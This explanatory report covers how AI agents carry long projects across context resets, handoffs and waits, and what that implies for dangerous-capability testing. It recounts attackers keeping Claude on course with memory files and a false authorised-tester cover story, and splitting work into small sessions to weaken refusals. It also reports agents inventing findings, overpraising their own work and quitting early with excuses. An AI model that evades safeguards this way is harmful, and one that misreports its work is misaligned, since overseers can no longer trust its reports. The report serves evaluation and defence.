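# How AI agents carry a project across sessions, and what this means for dangerous-capability tests

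## What does it mean for an AI agent to carry a project across sessions?

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by using tools in a loop. It opens a file or runs a command, takes in the result and picks the next step. Developers now give agents work that lasts hours or days, much of it in software. Longer work is difficult because the model's only information about a project is the text it is currently processing. That text has a maximum length, and each new session, or stretch of work, begins without it. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of earlier shifts. An agent carries a project across sessions if it completes the work despite this, using notes, files and whatever else remains from earlier sessions.

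This matters for AI safety when evaluators test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. A test may last an afternoon and cover a single step, while harmful projects such as network intrusions or weapons work run for days or weeks, with interruptions and delays. How much evaluators can learn from the short test about the long project depends partly on how well the agent carries its work from one session to the next.

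### Windows, sessions and harnesses

A harmless example is enough to explain the terms. Suppose a furniture shop asks an agent to move its website, which has 600 product pages, to a new hosting company, and the job takes three weeks. The owner sets two limits: the old site must stay online until she approves the new one, and no customer records may go onto the test server.

On the first morning, the agent's *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, holds little more than these instructions. It soon fills with file listings, page code, error messages and the agent's own earlier messages. A larger window helps up to a point. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an effect known as context rot, in which the model recalls any given part of the window less accurately as the window holds more text. The decline is gradual, and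 steeper in some models than in others. It has eased with newer models (Anthropic reports a substantial improvement in long-context retrieval for Claude Opus 4.6), but a three-week job will still outgrow most windows.

The *harness* is the software around the model that runs its tools, manages its context and starts its sessions. In the glossary for its coding agent, Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. A *session* is one continuous stretch of an agent's work, from loading its context to ending the session or clearing the context. Usage varies, however, and in its hosted agent service Anthropic uses "session" for the permanent log of everything that happened, which lasts beyond any one context window.

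By Wednesday the website agent's window is nearly full. The harness can use *compaction*, which replaces the long context with a shorter summary so that the same run can continue, or a *context reset*, which clears the window and starts again with only what was stored outside it. According to an engineering post by Anthropic, compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean slate, while a reset does but depends on the stored material being good enough to resume from.

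Both lose information. Suppose the agent noticed on Monday that the old hosting company's server also sends the shop's order confirmations by email. This doesn't matter for copying product pages, so Wednesday's summary leaves it out. Two weeks later the owner cancels the old hosting contract, and customers stop receiving confirmations. Anthropic warns of this kind of loss in its context-engineering post, where a detail's importance becomes apparent only after the summary has dropped it. Careful summarizing can't fully prevent this, because whoever writes the summary has to guess what later work will need.

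### What project state contains

*Project state* is everything a worker must know to continue a project. *External state* is the part stored outside the context window, in notes, files, databases, version history or the environment itself. The website job has six kinds of state.

| Kind of state | In the website move | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and its limits | Move 600 pages; keep the old site online until the owner approves; no customer records on the test server | The agent copies the whole database, customer records included, because that is quickest |
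| Established facts | The old server also sends order confirmations | Confirmations stop when the owner cancels the old contract |
| Finished work | 420 pages copied and checked | The agent copies them again and overwrites corrections the owner made by hand |
| Failed attempts and their reasons | The bulk export tool silently drops images with accented letters in their file names | The agent runs the same tool again and produces a site that looks complete |
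| Open tasks | 180 pages and the search function | The agent finds a working site and reports the job done |
| Awaited events | The registrar, the company that administers the web address, has yet to release it | The registrar's query goes unanswered and the transfer lapses |

Anthropic saw two of these losses when it had Claude Opus 4.5 build a large web application over many context windows. The agent tended to attempt too much at once and run out of context partway through a feature. The next instance then had to guess what had happened from half-built, undocumented code, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to run again. Later in the project, Anthropic says, a new instance would see that much of the application already worked and declare the job finished.

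The six kinds differ in how easily a newcomer can recover them. Finished work usually leaves traces, such as the 420 pages on the new server. Failed attempts and limits often leave none. For example, nothing on either server shows that the owner ruled out copying customer records. An agent that resumes by inspecting its surroundings will therefore tend to recover what exists and miss what somebody prohibited or already tried without success. Missing the failed attempts is serious in any long technical job. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gives debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems, as its typical multi-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that those problems make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts.

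State that persists too long can also cause harm. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents whose behaviour depends on stored records. Besides memories, these records include permissions, passwords and other credentials, promises made to outsiders, notes of where information came from, and conditions that should trigger the agent. A stored password may still give access after its owner meant that access to end. An old summary may override newer evidence because nothing marks it as expired. The survey coded 435 works, which it presents as a map of the field and not a census, and found that researchers concentrated more on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how they correct it or give it up. For the website agent, "The owner approved the homepage design by email on the 9th" is a much better note than "the owner approved the design", because a later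 reader can check it and see how old it is.

### Three kinds of break

A project can break off in different ways, and an agent that copes with one may fail at another.

At a *context boundary*, the harness clears or compresses the model's context window. Everything else, including the website, the model and its tools, stays the same. Before the break, the agent must select what will matter and write it down so that a reader with no background can use it. Afterward, it must retrieve the right note and act on it.

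A *handoff* passes the project from one person, agent or model instance to another. In the second week, the website agent gives the payment page to a freelance developer. She has different tools and habits, perhaps fewer permissions, and no reason to take the agent's notes on trust. The agent must work out what information she lacks, including facts so familiar to it that it may not think to mention them. She must decide which of its claims to verify and whether she has the authority to act on them. If the notes say the owner has agreed to a short outage on Sunday, for example, she should call the owner to confirm. The line between a context reset and a handoff is blurry, because the instance that resumes after a reset has only the written record to go on. Anthropic describes a reset as starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff. But a model can understand notes written by the same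 model more easily than a stranger could, because it can expect the same conventions. It probably also has the same blind spots.

In a *waiting period*, the project cannot advance because it depends on an outside event. For example, the registrar needs five days to release the web address, and meanwhile the shop adds thirty new products to the old site. The agent's note that all pages are on the new server was true when written but is now wrong. Good notes don't prevent this problem and may make it worse, since the agent is more likely to skip the check in its next session if the record is clear and confident. Handling a waiting period well means knowing what the project is waiting for and until when, leaving the blocked part alone in the meantime, and checking that old facts are still true before acting on them. A model that is not running also cannot detect that the registrar has replied,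 so a timer, an incoming message or a person has to start it. Ding and colleagues list this "trigger state" as a separate type.

The breaks often coincide. Over the registrar's five days, the harness ends the session, and the company may well have switched to a newer model by the time work resumes. But a test can separate the breaks, and which one it includes determines what it measures. Clearing an agent's context window while the environment stays the same measures selection and retrieval, but not whether the agent would have noticed the thirty new products.

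### Who holds the state

The same project can succeed with very different divisions of labour, depending on whether a person, the harness or the model keeps the record.

Suppose the shop owner's nephew starts every session by giving the agent half a page on where things stand, what failed last time and what to do today. If the agent then does well, it has shown that it can work from a good briefing, but the continuity comes largely from the nephew, who decided what was relevant. Claude Code does something similar with a file of instructions that a person writes and the harness loads at the start of every session. Anthropic advises users to add to the file whenever they find themselves typing the same correction again.

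The harness can hold the state instead. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that writes every event to a log outside both the model's context window and the harness process. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. Nobody has to guess in advance what to keep, but something must still choose which parts of a long log go back into the limited window. A result from such a system depends on both the model and the harness, and may not hold if either changes. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its perceived context limit, so Anthropic's engineers built context resets into the harness. Opus 4.5 did not do this, which made the resets unnecessary.

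Finally, the model can write its own notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory in which it can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Claude Code has a similar feature, in which the model chooses what to save based on what would be useful in a future conversation. Success under these conditions is the strongest evidence about the model, because the model had to recognise what would matter, record it, find it again and use it. But the harness still controls part of the process. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's index of notes, whichever comes first, and the model has to look up the rest. Compaction divides the work further, because the harness triggers it and the model writes the summary.

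The distinction matters for judging danger. A competent criminal can keep track of the project in a notebook and use the model for one step at a time, so the model's inability to keep notes would barely slow him down. An unsupervised agent has no such help. If a model fails a test of self-written notes, that is some reassurance about the unsupervised agent but little about the criminal. If a model succeeds by relying on a tester's careful briefings, that is some evidence that it could help the criminal but little evidence that it could carry the project unsupervised.

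### Tests of parts, and the whole project

A *dangerous-capability test* evaluates whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability "dangerous" only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm, so impressive performance alone is not enough. Spelling out that route requires a *threat model*, an explicit account of who could cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources. The same AI model may give almost no help to a novice who lacks a laboratory but a great deal to an organisation that already has one.

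A *component test* checks whether a model can do a single step of a harmful project in isolation, such as finding a software flaw or writing a laboratory protocol. These tests are cheaper and safer than staging an entire attack, and when a model fails, the evaluator can see where.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. To calculate it, METR times human experts on a set of tasks, or estimates their times where it has no reliable measurement. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Despite the name, the horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long it can keep working; agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The tasks are also self-contained.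 METR (2026) notes that most human work lasting months involves collaboration, but no task in its suite includes a back-and-forth with a person. METR therefore does not know whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need regular feedback from a manager.

Component tests can miss part of what the website job requires. An examiner could check separately whether the agent can copy a batch of pages, configure the mail server and transfer a web address. For each test, the examiner gives the agent a correct project state by writing out the task, the relevant facts and the limits. During the real job, the agent has to produce that state itself in earlier sessions, and the next step builds on any errors in it. But three weeks also give the agent time for second attempts that a short test may not allow, the half-finished site preserves much of the record even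 without notes, and a person may supply the rest. Component tests could therefore overstate or understate what a system can finish.

Two results from biology show that a large gain on a written step need not produce a measurable gain in finished work. According to CSIS, non-experts with access to a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. This is weak evidence about agents, and the models are old by now. The people in the laboratory could keep track of their own projects, and they may have struggled more with the manual work than with continuity. For agents that must also keep track of the project themselves, the question is whether a system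 that passes every component test separately can finish the whole project.

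## How long do real harmful projects last, and how have attackers kept AI-run operations going?

Whether a whole project is harder than its parts depends a good deal on how long it runs and how often work on it stops. A project's length can be measured in *working time*, the time a person or program spends acting on it, or in *calendar time*, which runs from the first step to the last and includes nights, deliveries, delays and idle weeks. The website move in the previous section took three weeks of calendar time but might have needed only twenty hours of work. METR's time horizon covers only working time.

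The distinction matters because speeding up an agent affects context resets and waiting periods differently. The number of context resets grows with the amount of work, so an agent that works ten times faster goes through roughly the same number in a tenth of the time. Waiting periods don't shrink in this way, because a faster model can't hurry a registrar, a supplier or a victim who hasn't yet opened an email. As agents speed up, waiting should therefore take up a growing share of a project's calendar time.

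### Projects that people ran

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, ran the best-documented private weapons programme. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs its history partly from interviews with imprisoned members. The group began with biological weapons in 1990, and its releases that year and in 1993 caused no known deaths. In 1993 it also began work on the nerve agent sarin. Members used sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen.

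Progress was uneven. The group's large sarin plant leaked and never reached its planned output. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the group's buildings, and the leaders halted production and got rid of most of what they had. Eleven weeks later, expecting a police raid, members made a new batch within days. Seiichi Endo, who had led the biological work, took charge, and Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist who had developed the process, helped him.

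The sarin project therefore took about two years. The group made the batch for its best-known attack in only days, but this depended on what it had learned before. A component test that supplied correct instructions and covered only the last step would not measure that earlier learning. Danzig and colleagues also stress tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and can't fully write down. Some of Aum's project state was probably tacit, in which case even perfect notes would not have let a newcomer take over.

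Intrusions can also last far longer than the time attackers spend actively working on them. The security firm Mandiant (2013) reported in *APT1* that one Chinese group kept access to its victims' networks for an average of 356 days, and in one case for four years and ten months, returning periodically to steal more data. The software company SolarWinds reported that the intruders who used its products to spy on its customers were inside its systems by September 2019. They made trial changes to its software that autumn and added working malicious code in February 2020. Customers began to receive the code in late March, and the campaign did not become public until December.

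The people doing such work also change. Brian Krebs's *Conti Ransomware Group Diaries, Part II* (2022) uses leaked chats to describe a criminal gang whose junior members left so often that managers had to keep recruiting. Each time someone left, others had to take over the work, whether or not anyone had prepared for the handoff.

But some harmful projects are short. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which people linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from first access to bulk data theft at a software company within hours. Another actor attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, adapting one successful approach to each.

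A long campaign may be little more than a series of such short jobs. An extortionist who attacks a new victim every day for a month has to carry over his methods, his list of targets and whatever he has stolen, but the twentieth break-in doesn't depend on the nineteenth. By contrast, Aum's last batch relied on what members had learned from earlier ones. Most of the AI-run operations described below are more like the extortionist's campaign than Aum's two-year project, so they are better evidence that agents can repeat work across sessions than that they can complete a long project in which each step builds on the last.

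### Standing instructions in a file

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an early case of a criminal using stored text to keep an agent on course. The criminal, whom Anthropic labels GTG-2002 (for "Generative Threat Group", its term for an actor abusing AI), used Claude Code to steal data and extort the data's owners. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services.

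The operator kept standing instructions in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's instruction file. It contained preferred methods, rules for ranking targets, and a cover story that the operator was an authorised security tester. Each new session of Claude started from these instructions, under the operator's direction. The file mostly covered how Claude should work, and seems to have held little about the project's progress. Anthropic calls it a preferential guide and says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take.

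The operator had to write the cover story only once. Every later session began with the same false account of who was asking and why, and the file containing it stayed intact even when a session went badly.

Anthropic also published simulated versions of the operation's documents. The simulated instruction file includes directions for Claude to maintain logs and retain context, and a simulated summary lists the overall goal, the current focus and the targets the operator had abandoned. If the real summaries were similar, the operation kept a record of its abandoned attempts as well as its methods, but Anthropic doesn't say how closely the simulated versions follow the originals.

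A project's length alone is weak evidence about an agent's memory. In the same report, Anthropic described another campaign, in which a Chinese actor spent nine months attacking Vietnamese targets, apparently including telecommunications providers and government databases. The actor used Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst in almost every phase. Anthropic mentions no stored memory in this case, so the people involved probably kept track of the project themselves.

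### Several days of espionage, with office hours

The following November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a much more automated operation, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

GTG-1002 stored project state in at least two places. The attackers built orchestration software around Claude, and this software tracked the state of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and collected results across sessions. Claude also wrote structured markdown files (text files with simple formatting) recording what it had found, which credentials and data it had obtained, and how far the attack had progressed. Developers use similar progress files for ordinary software work.

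Later sessions of Claude resumed from this material after interruptions, and human operators used the files to hand work to one another. According to Anthropic, Claude kept its operational context across sessions over several days, and nobody had to reconstruct progress by hand. The company also saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions met their goals. It doesn't say whether those teams used Claude's files.

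It is hard to tell how much of the continuity came from the model. In one passage, Anthropic credits Claude with maintaining context, and in another it credits the orchestration software with maintaining attack state, which could both be true. The difference may not matter to a defender facing this group, but it matters a lot to an evaluator who wants to know what the same model could do with a simpler harness.

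Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based the figure on the pace of operations, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials and made the final decision on which data to take.

Two worked examples in the report give a sense of the rhythm:

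| Part of the operation | Claude's autonomous work | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If we pair the short times with each other and the long times with each other, people account for about 3 to 5 percent of the time in these examples. This is well below the 10 to 20 percent figure, presumably because that figure covers more than the reviews. Neither figure appears to include the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that work the hardest and most human-intensive part. He thought the operation would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

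Klein also told CyberScoop that the group worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently did nothing on one Chinese holiday. Claude can work on weekends, but after reconnaissance, for example, it did not continue until a person had reviewed its findings. If a four-hour task finished on a Friday evening, the project could wait more than two days for a two-minute review, and the stored state then had to be good enough for the work to restart on Monday. So even in the most automated operation that Anthropic had seen at the time, much of the calendar time depended on the operators' schedule.

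Those reviews were useful because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic says the attackers had to validate every claimed result, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The problem could get worse in a long project, because when Claude reads a progress file in the next session, an invented password looks the same as a real one. Anthropic doesn't report how often false findings reached the files or how much time they wasted.

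### What critics said about the November report

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Much of the criticism concerned its lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as the addresses of attacking computers) that let others recognise the same attacker. Without these traces, defenders can't tell whether they were victims of the same campaign, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing he and his followers could act on and that existing defences already detected the techniques it described. BleepingComputer reported in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025)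 that it had received no answer to its own requests for technical information.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to give them to the general public. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about defenders, at least for those who received the indicators. It doesn't help outsiders check Anthropic's account.

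Other critics doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group said he didn't believe attackers could get so much useful work out of models that frustrated everyone else. Anthropic's later cases are evidence against his view, although they come from the company whose claim he doubted. Ars Technica also asked how much the autonomy mattered if only a few attacks succeeded. That is still unclear, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the same group would have breached by ordinary means.

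The most relevant objection came from Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that the public still didn't know how the chains of agents operated, where the model hallucinated or how often people had to intervene. Without those details, outsiders can't easily tell whether Claude resumed cleanly every morning or an operator spent twenty minutes each morning correcting its notes. None of these critics singled out the claim about stored records, but they couldn't confirm it either.

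MITRE, a US non-profit, has since added the campaign to its public catalogue of attack techniques. The entry lists the markdown files and also servers that kept operational state across sessions. But MITRE appears to have drawn on Anthropic's account, so the entry shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Campaign memory and shared doctrine

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time the company published domains, network addresses and other indicators for several cases. Outside investigators have corroborated parts of a few of the cases. Microsoft, for example, had already described a technique that one Russian espionage group used against hotel guests. This corroboration covers what the attackers did to their victims, but Anthropic is still the only source for the claims about what they stored between sessions.

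The clearest account of how attackers stored project information concerns GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic says the group maintained a "persistent campaign memory" of target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each engagement and standing instructions. New sessions could start mid-campaign with this context. This is much closer to full project state than GTG-2002's instruction file, because it covers progress as well as methods.

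The operation also saved the findings from each round of reconnaissance to a persistent project memory and used them to widen the set of targets for the next round. Other agents built up a knowledge base for research into software weaknesses. Thirteen collection agents gathered public material on a schedule while their owners were away, so no person had to remember where the work had stopped.

Attackers seem to have learned to distrust the model's reports. GTG-10007's operators told agents to use project memory and to require evidence. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked the thirty AI companies, kept a separate file defining the scope of work for each target. The agents' findings had to pass a second test before going into a running report. Checking findings first is a sensible response to the false claims that troubled GTG-1002, because an error is easier to remove before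 later sessions build on it. Anthropic gives no figures on how well the checks worked.

Some stored material contained instructions rather than a record of where the project stood. The Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, ran much of its work through Claude Code skills, which are saved instructions for a particular kind of task. Its agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's tools, and resumed work on the tools after a detection. The people in the group stepped in mainly to revise the skills.

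Influence operations made even heavier use of fixed instructions. One actor, whom Anthropic calls GTG-84002 and links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. Across hundreds of sessions, a master doctrine file gave the persona the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The same person managed five lines of work this way, including a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts and testimony written for delivery at the United Nations. According to Anthropic, it was mainly the persona's purpose and point of view that carried over between sessions. That can be enough for much of a propaganda operation's work, because a new article rarely depends on the technical details of earlier ones.

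Several people in GTG-84006, which Anthropic links to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, used a shared agent platform in which each workspace had its own long-term memory files. Over time they added banned words, approved sources, account-management rules and ways to avoid detection to these files. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing each session. One participant loaded the movement's founding doctrine into memory for others to reuse. People still supervised the work through a committee that approved content and a chain of reviewers.

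Shared files can also replace some of the contact between people. Anthropic observes that, with a central setup like this, the people producing content never needed to coordinate or even know one another. A newcomer could open a workspace and get both the agent and the group's rules, whereas in an ordinary handoff the person leaving has to explain the job. A mistaken rule would presumably spread just as easily.

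Memory wasn't necessary for every long operation. In Bangladesh, one person used a custom program to request fabricated news from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. They rotated through 29 accounts and queued videos well ahead of publication. Each batch could start almost from nothing, because the program contained everything that had to stay the same. When an operation runs for months with little supervision, evaluators should therefore check what information had to carry over between sessions before crediting the model with maintaining continuity.

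Attackers' records can survive a ban if they are kept outside the AI company's systems. After Anthropic removed a reseller platform that served virologists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, the operator regained access within days and was developing the platform further from new accounts within weeks. A ban cuts off access to the model but often leaves the project state in place, so how far it sets the attacker back depends on how quickly another account, or another company's model, can resume the work.

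In these cases, people still made the decisions they cared about most. Anthropic says that humans remained heavily involved in the cyber operations, choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from the findings. It adds that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. Memory and scheduling let some agents run for hours or days without supervision, but the harm also depended on other factors.

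These cases are also a biased sample, because Anthropic chose them for being notable, not typical. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do, but much less of what they do on their own computers or with other models. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop in 2025 that it would make more sense for a state group that wanted to use AI agents for hacking to build something in-house. If she is right, the most careful operations may never appear in reports like these. The reports also give no count of operations that collapsed because an agent lost track of where it was in the project.

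### When people carry the project

Several projects in Anthropic's cases on surveillance, weapons and biology ran over many sessions, but the company rarely describes an AI memory in them. The projects seem to have carried over from one session to the next mostly through people, files and ordinary office procedures.

| Case | Time or extent | What carried the work forward | Who resumed it |
|---|---|---|---|
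| Guided-weapons cell in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) | Many sessions, total time not given | Software, including an offline simulation toolkit | The cell's members, directing several Claude instances |
| Researcher planning experiments on avian influenza | Several weeks, thousands of messages | No AI memory mentioned | The researcher, using two Claude models in turn |
| Recruitment of informants among Uyghurs in Syria (GTG-14010) | Several days | Structured profiles and formatted reports | The operator, then probably a case officer |
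| Local state security bureau in China (part of GTG-14021) | Daily briefings | Templates and a manual on using AI | The bureau's staff |

A physical test can interrupt work with an AI, as it did for the Yemen cell. Its members gave separate Claude instances the roles of programmer, researcher and reviewer, and then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours they returned to Claude to work out why. Claude could learn what had happened at the test site only from what the members reported or uploaded. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

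In the influenza case, the researcher switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to Haiku 4.5 partway through, after Anthropic retired the older model, and continued the work. Switching models is easy when a person who understands the project can explain it to the new one. Anthropic judged that these weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

The gap between working time and calendar time was largest in another biology case. Someone spent about an hour using Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application covered the hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans. Carrying out the research would mean working with live viruses and animals, and infections take the same time to run their course however quickly the application is written. On a different project, a researcher redesigning toxins by computer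 wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

Some people also kept the project out of the model's memory to hide its purpose. The weapons developers split their work across many sessions so that no single session would reveal what it was for. GTG-1002 likewise gave Claude small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor, GTG-30006, but that its safeguards performed less consistently when the actor broke the work into smaller, later sessions. A context reset helps such users because it removes information that might lead the model to refuse.

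The same trick is much older than AI. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the overall goal. But a worker who doesn't know the goal can't plan toward it or notice that two finished pieces won't fit together. Another person has to do that, or a program like GTG-1002's orchestration software. GTG-2002 avoided part of the problem by giving Claude a false purpose and saving it in a file, so Claude could work on the whole project without being told what it was really for.

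## How do agents keep their place when the context is cleared?

The files that attackers used to restart Claude in the middle of a campaign are standard tools in software development. Developers have several ways to give a new session the project state it needs. These methods differ in who records the state, when, and how the next session retrieves it, so each tends to lose different information.

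### Compaction

Compaction needs the least preparation. The model doesn't have to find or open anything afterward, because the summary is already in its window.

Anthropic describes compaction as irreversible unless the harness has stored the original messages elsewhere. The same is true of *context trimming*, a milder technique in which the harness deletes old tool results or the model's earlier reasoning and leaves the rest unchanged. Anthropic gives no figures for how often either technique loses something important.

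The losses can add up over a long run, because a fact from the first day has to survive many compactions. If each summary has a 95 percent chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact has about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten summaries. The chance is probably higher for facts that look important and lower for facts that look trivial.

### Notes, task lists and version history

A *progress file* is a text file that the agent updates as it works and reads at the start of the next session. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), a guide to multi-day computing projects, recommends recording the current status, completed tasks, known limitations, the accuracy reached at key points, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed. Anthropic considers the failed approaches the most important part. The guide's sample entry names the method an agent first tried for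 solving a set of equations and the one it switched to, and explains in half a line why the first was unsuitable.

The agent should update the file continuously, because a session can end without warning, for example when a laboratory's allotted computer time runs out. The agent also has to start the next session by reading the file, so Anthropic advises putting that instruction in the project brief. Even then, the file contains only what the agent chose to write down.

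A *task list* gives each piece of work a status. Someone writes the list at the start, and the agent updates the statuses as it works. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes a plan file with small milestones, a test for each one, and a rule that the agent must repair a failed milestone before moving on. The file also has notes on past decisions, so the agent doesn't keep switching between two designs.

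Codex can also store a single overall objective, called a goal. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a goal as a condition for completion, a way to check it and the constraints that the agent must respect. According to a user's technical notes, erbanku's *Codex /goal Implementation* (2026), the software keeps the goal in a small database and marks it as active, paused, complete or limited by budget. The last status is useful because a project that has used up its budget can look finished.

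Task lists record what remains to be done but usually not why earlier attempts failed. A task's listed status can also be wrong. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre, so when an agent marks its own task "done", the next session has only weak evidence that the task is complete.

*Version history* is a series of saved snapshots of the project's files. Programmers usually keep it with a program called Git. Each snapshot, or *commit*, has a short message describing the change. The agent commits after each meaningful piece of work. In the next session, it reads the recent messages and can go back to an earlier version if something has broken. Git records exactly what changed in the files, even if the agent describes it badly. But it doesn't record attempts that the agent deleted before committing, or anything outside the files,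 such as a phone call from the shop owner.

Anthropic's scientific guide describes a project that used a progress file, along with a reference program for checking results. Over a few days, with several restarts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts how the afterglow of the Big Bang should look. The program's results came within one percent of those from CLASS, an established program for the same purpose. This project is a better example of steps that build on one another than the attackers' repeated break-ins, because a small error early in such a calculation silently distorts everything after it.

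The project was also unusually favourable, because the agent could check its results against CLASS at any time. Someone trying to make something new often has no correct answer to check against. Anthropic adds that the agent made mistakes a cosmologist would have spotted at once, and that the program isn't ready for professional use.

### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic described a harness that combined a progress file, a task list and version history. The test project was a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website. The harness was meant to prevent the two failures described earlier, in which the agent tried to build the whole application at once, or saw a partly built one and declared the job finished.

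The first session, which Anthropic calls the *initializer agent*, builds none of the features. It writes a script that starts the application, an empty progress log and a list of more than 200 features that the finished website should have, all marked as failing. It then makes the first commit. Every later session follows roughly the same routine:

1. Read the progress log and the recent commits.
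2. Run the script, and check that the application still works.
3. Choose one unfinished feature and build it.
4. Test the feature in a browser, as a user would.
5. Mark the feature as passing, commit the code and update the log.

Working on one feature at a time makes it less likely that the context will run out halfway through a large change. Anthropic also tells the agent to leave the code orderly and free of major bugs at the end of each session, so the next session can start on a new feature without cleaning up first. The long list of failing features helps keep the agent from stopping too early, because the agent can see how much is missing.

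The browser test was meant to prevent a third failure, in which agents marked features complete without checking that they worked for a user. Anthropic also stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to make improper changes to it than to ordinary text. Agents could change only whether a feature was marked as passing or failing, so they couldn't finish the project by deleting the difficult parts.

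Anthropic's scientific guide adds a cruder safeguard called the Ralph loop. Whenever the agent stops, the harness sends it back to work with a prompt asking whether it has really finished, up to a set number of times. Anthropic says this helps because current models sometimes stop partway through a task and give an excuse, such as that it's getting late.

In this design, people decided what kinds of state to record and when to read that state, so a good result is evidence about what the model can do with that help. VentureBeat noted that the demonstration covered only web applications, and that Anthropic didn't yet know whether one general agent or several specialised ones would work better.

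### Context anxiety and outdated harnesses

Some models also stop early when they near their perceived context limit. Anthropic's engineers saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and called it *context anxiety*, a name for the behaviour that doesn't imply the model feels anything.

With compaction alone, the model could still behave as though it was near the end, because the same run continued. Context resets worked better. Anthropic found that they made runs slower, more expensive and harder to manage, but considered them essential for Sonnet 4.5.

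The habit was gone or largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, and the resets had become what Anthropic called "dead weight". The engineer in charge removed them and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

This is consistent with the November post, in which Opus 4.5 failed to build a good web application from a short request even with compaction, because the later harness gave it much more than compaction. One agent expanded the request into a detailed plan, another built the features one at a time, and a third tested the result. Opus 4.5 may well have needed this planning, step-by-step building and testing even though it no longer needed the fresh start.

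Opus 4.6 needed even less help. The engineer stopped dividing the work into single features, and the model built a music production program in a session that stayed coherent for more than two hours. The planning agent was still useful, because without it the model set out to build a simpler application. The testing agent also kept finding gaps, including a record button that switched on and off but didn't record.

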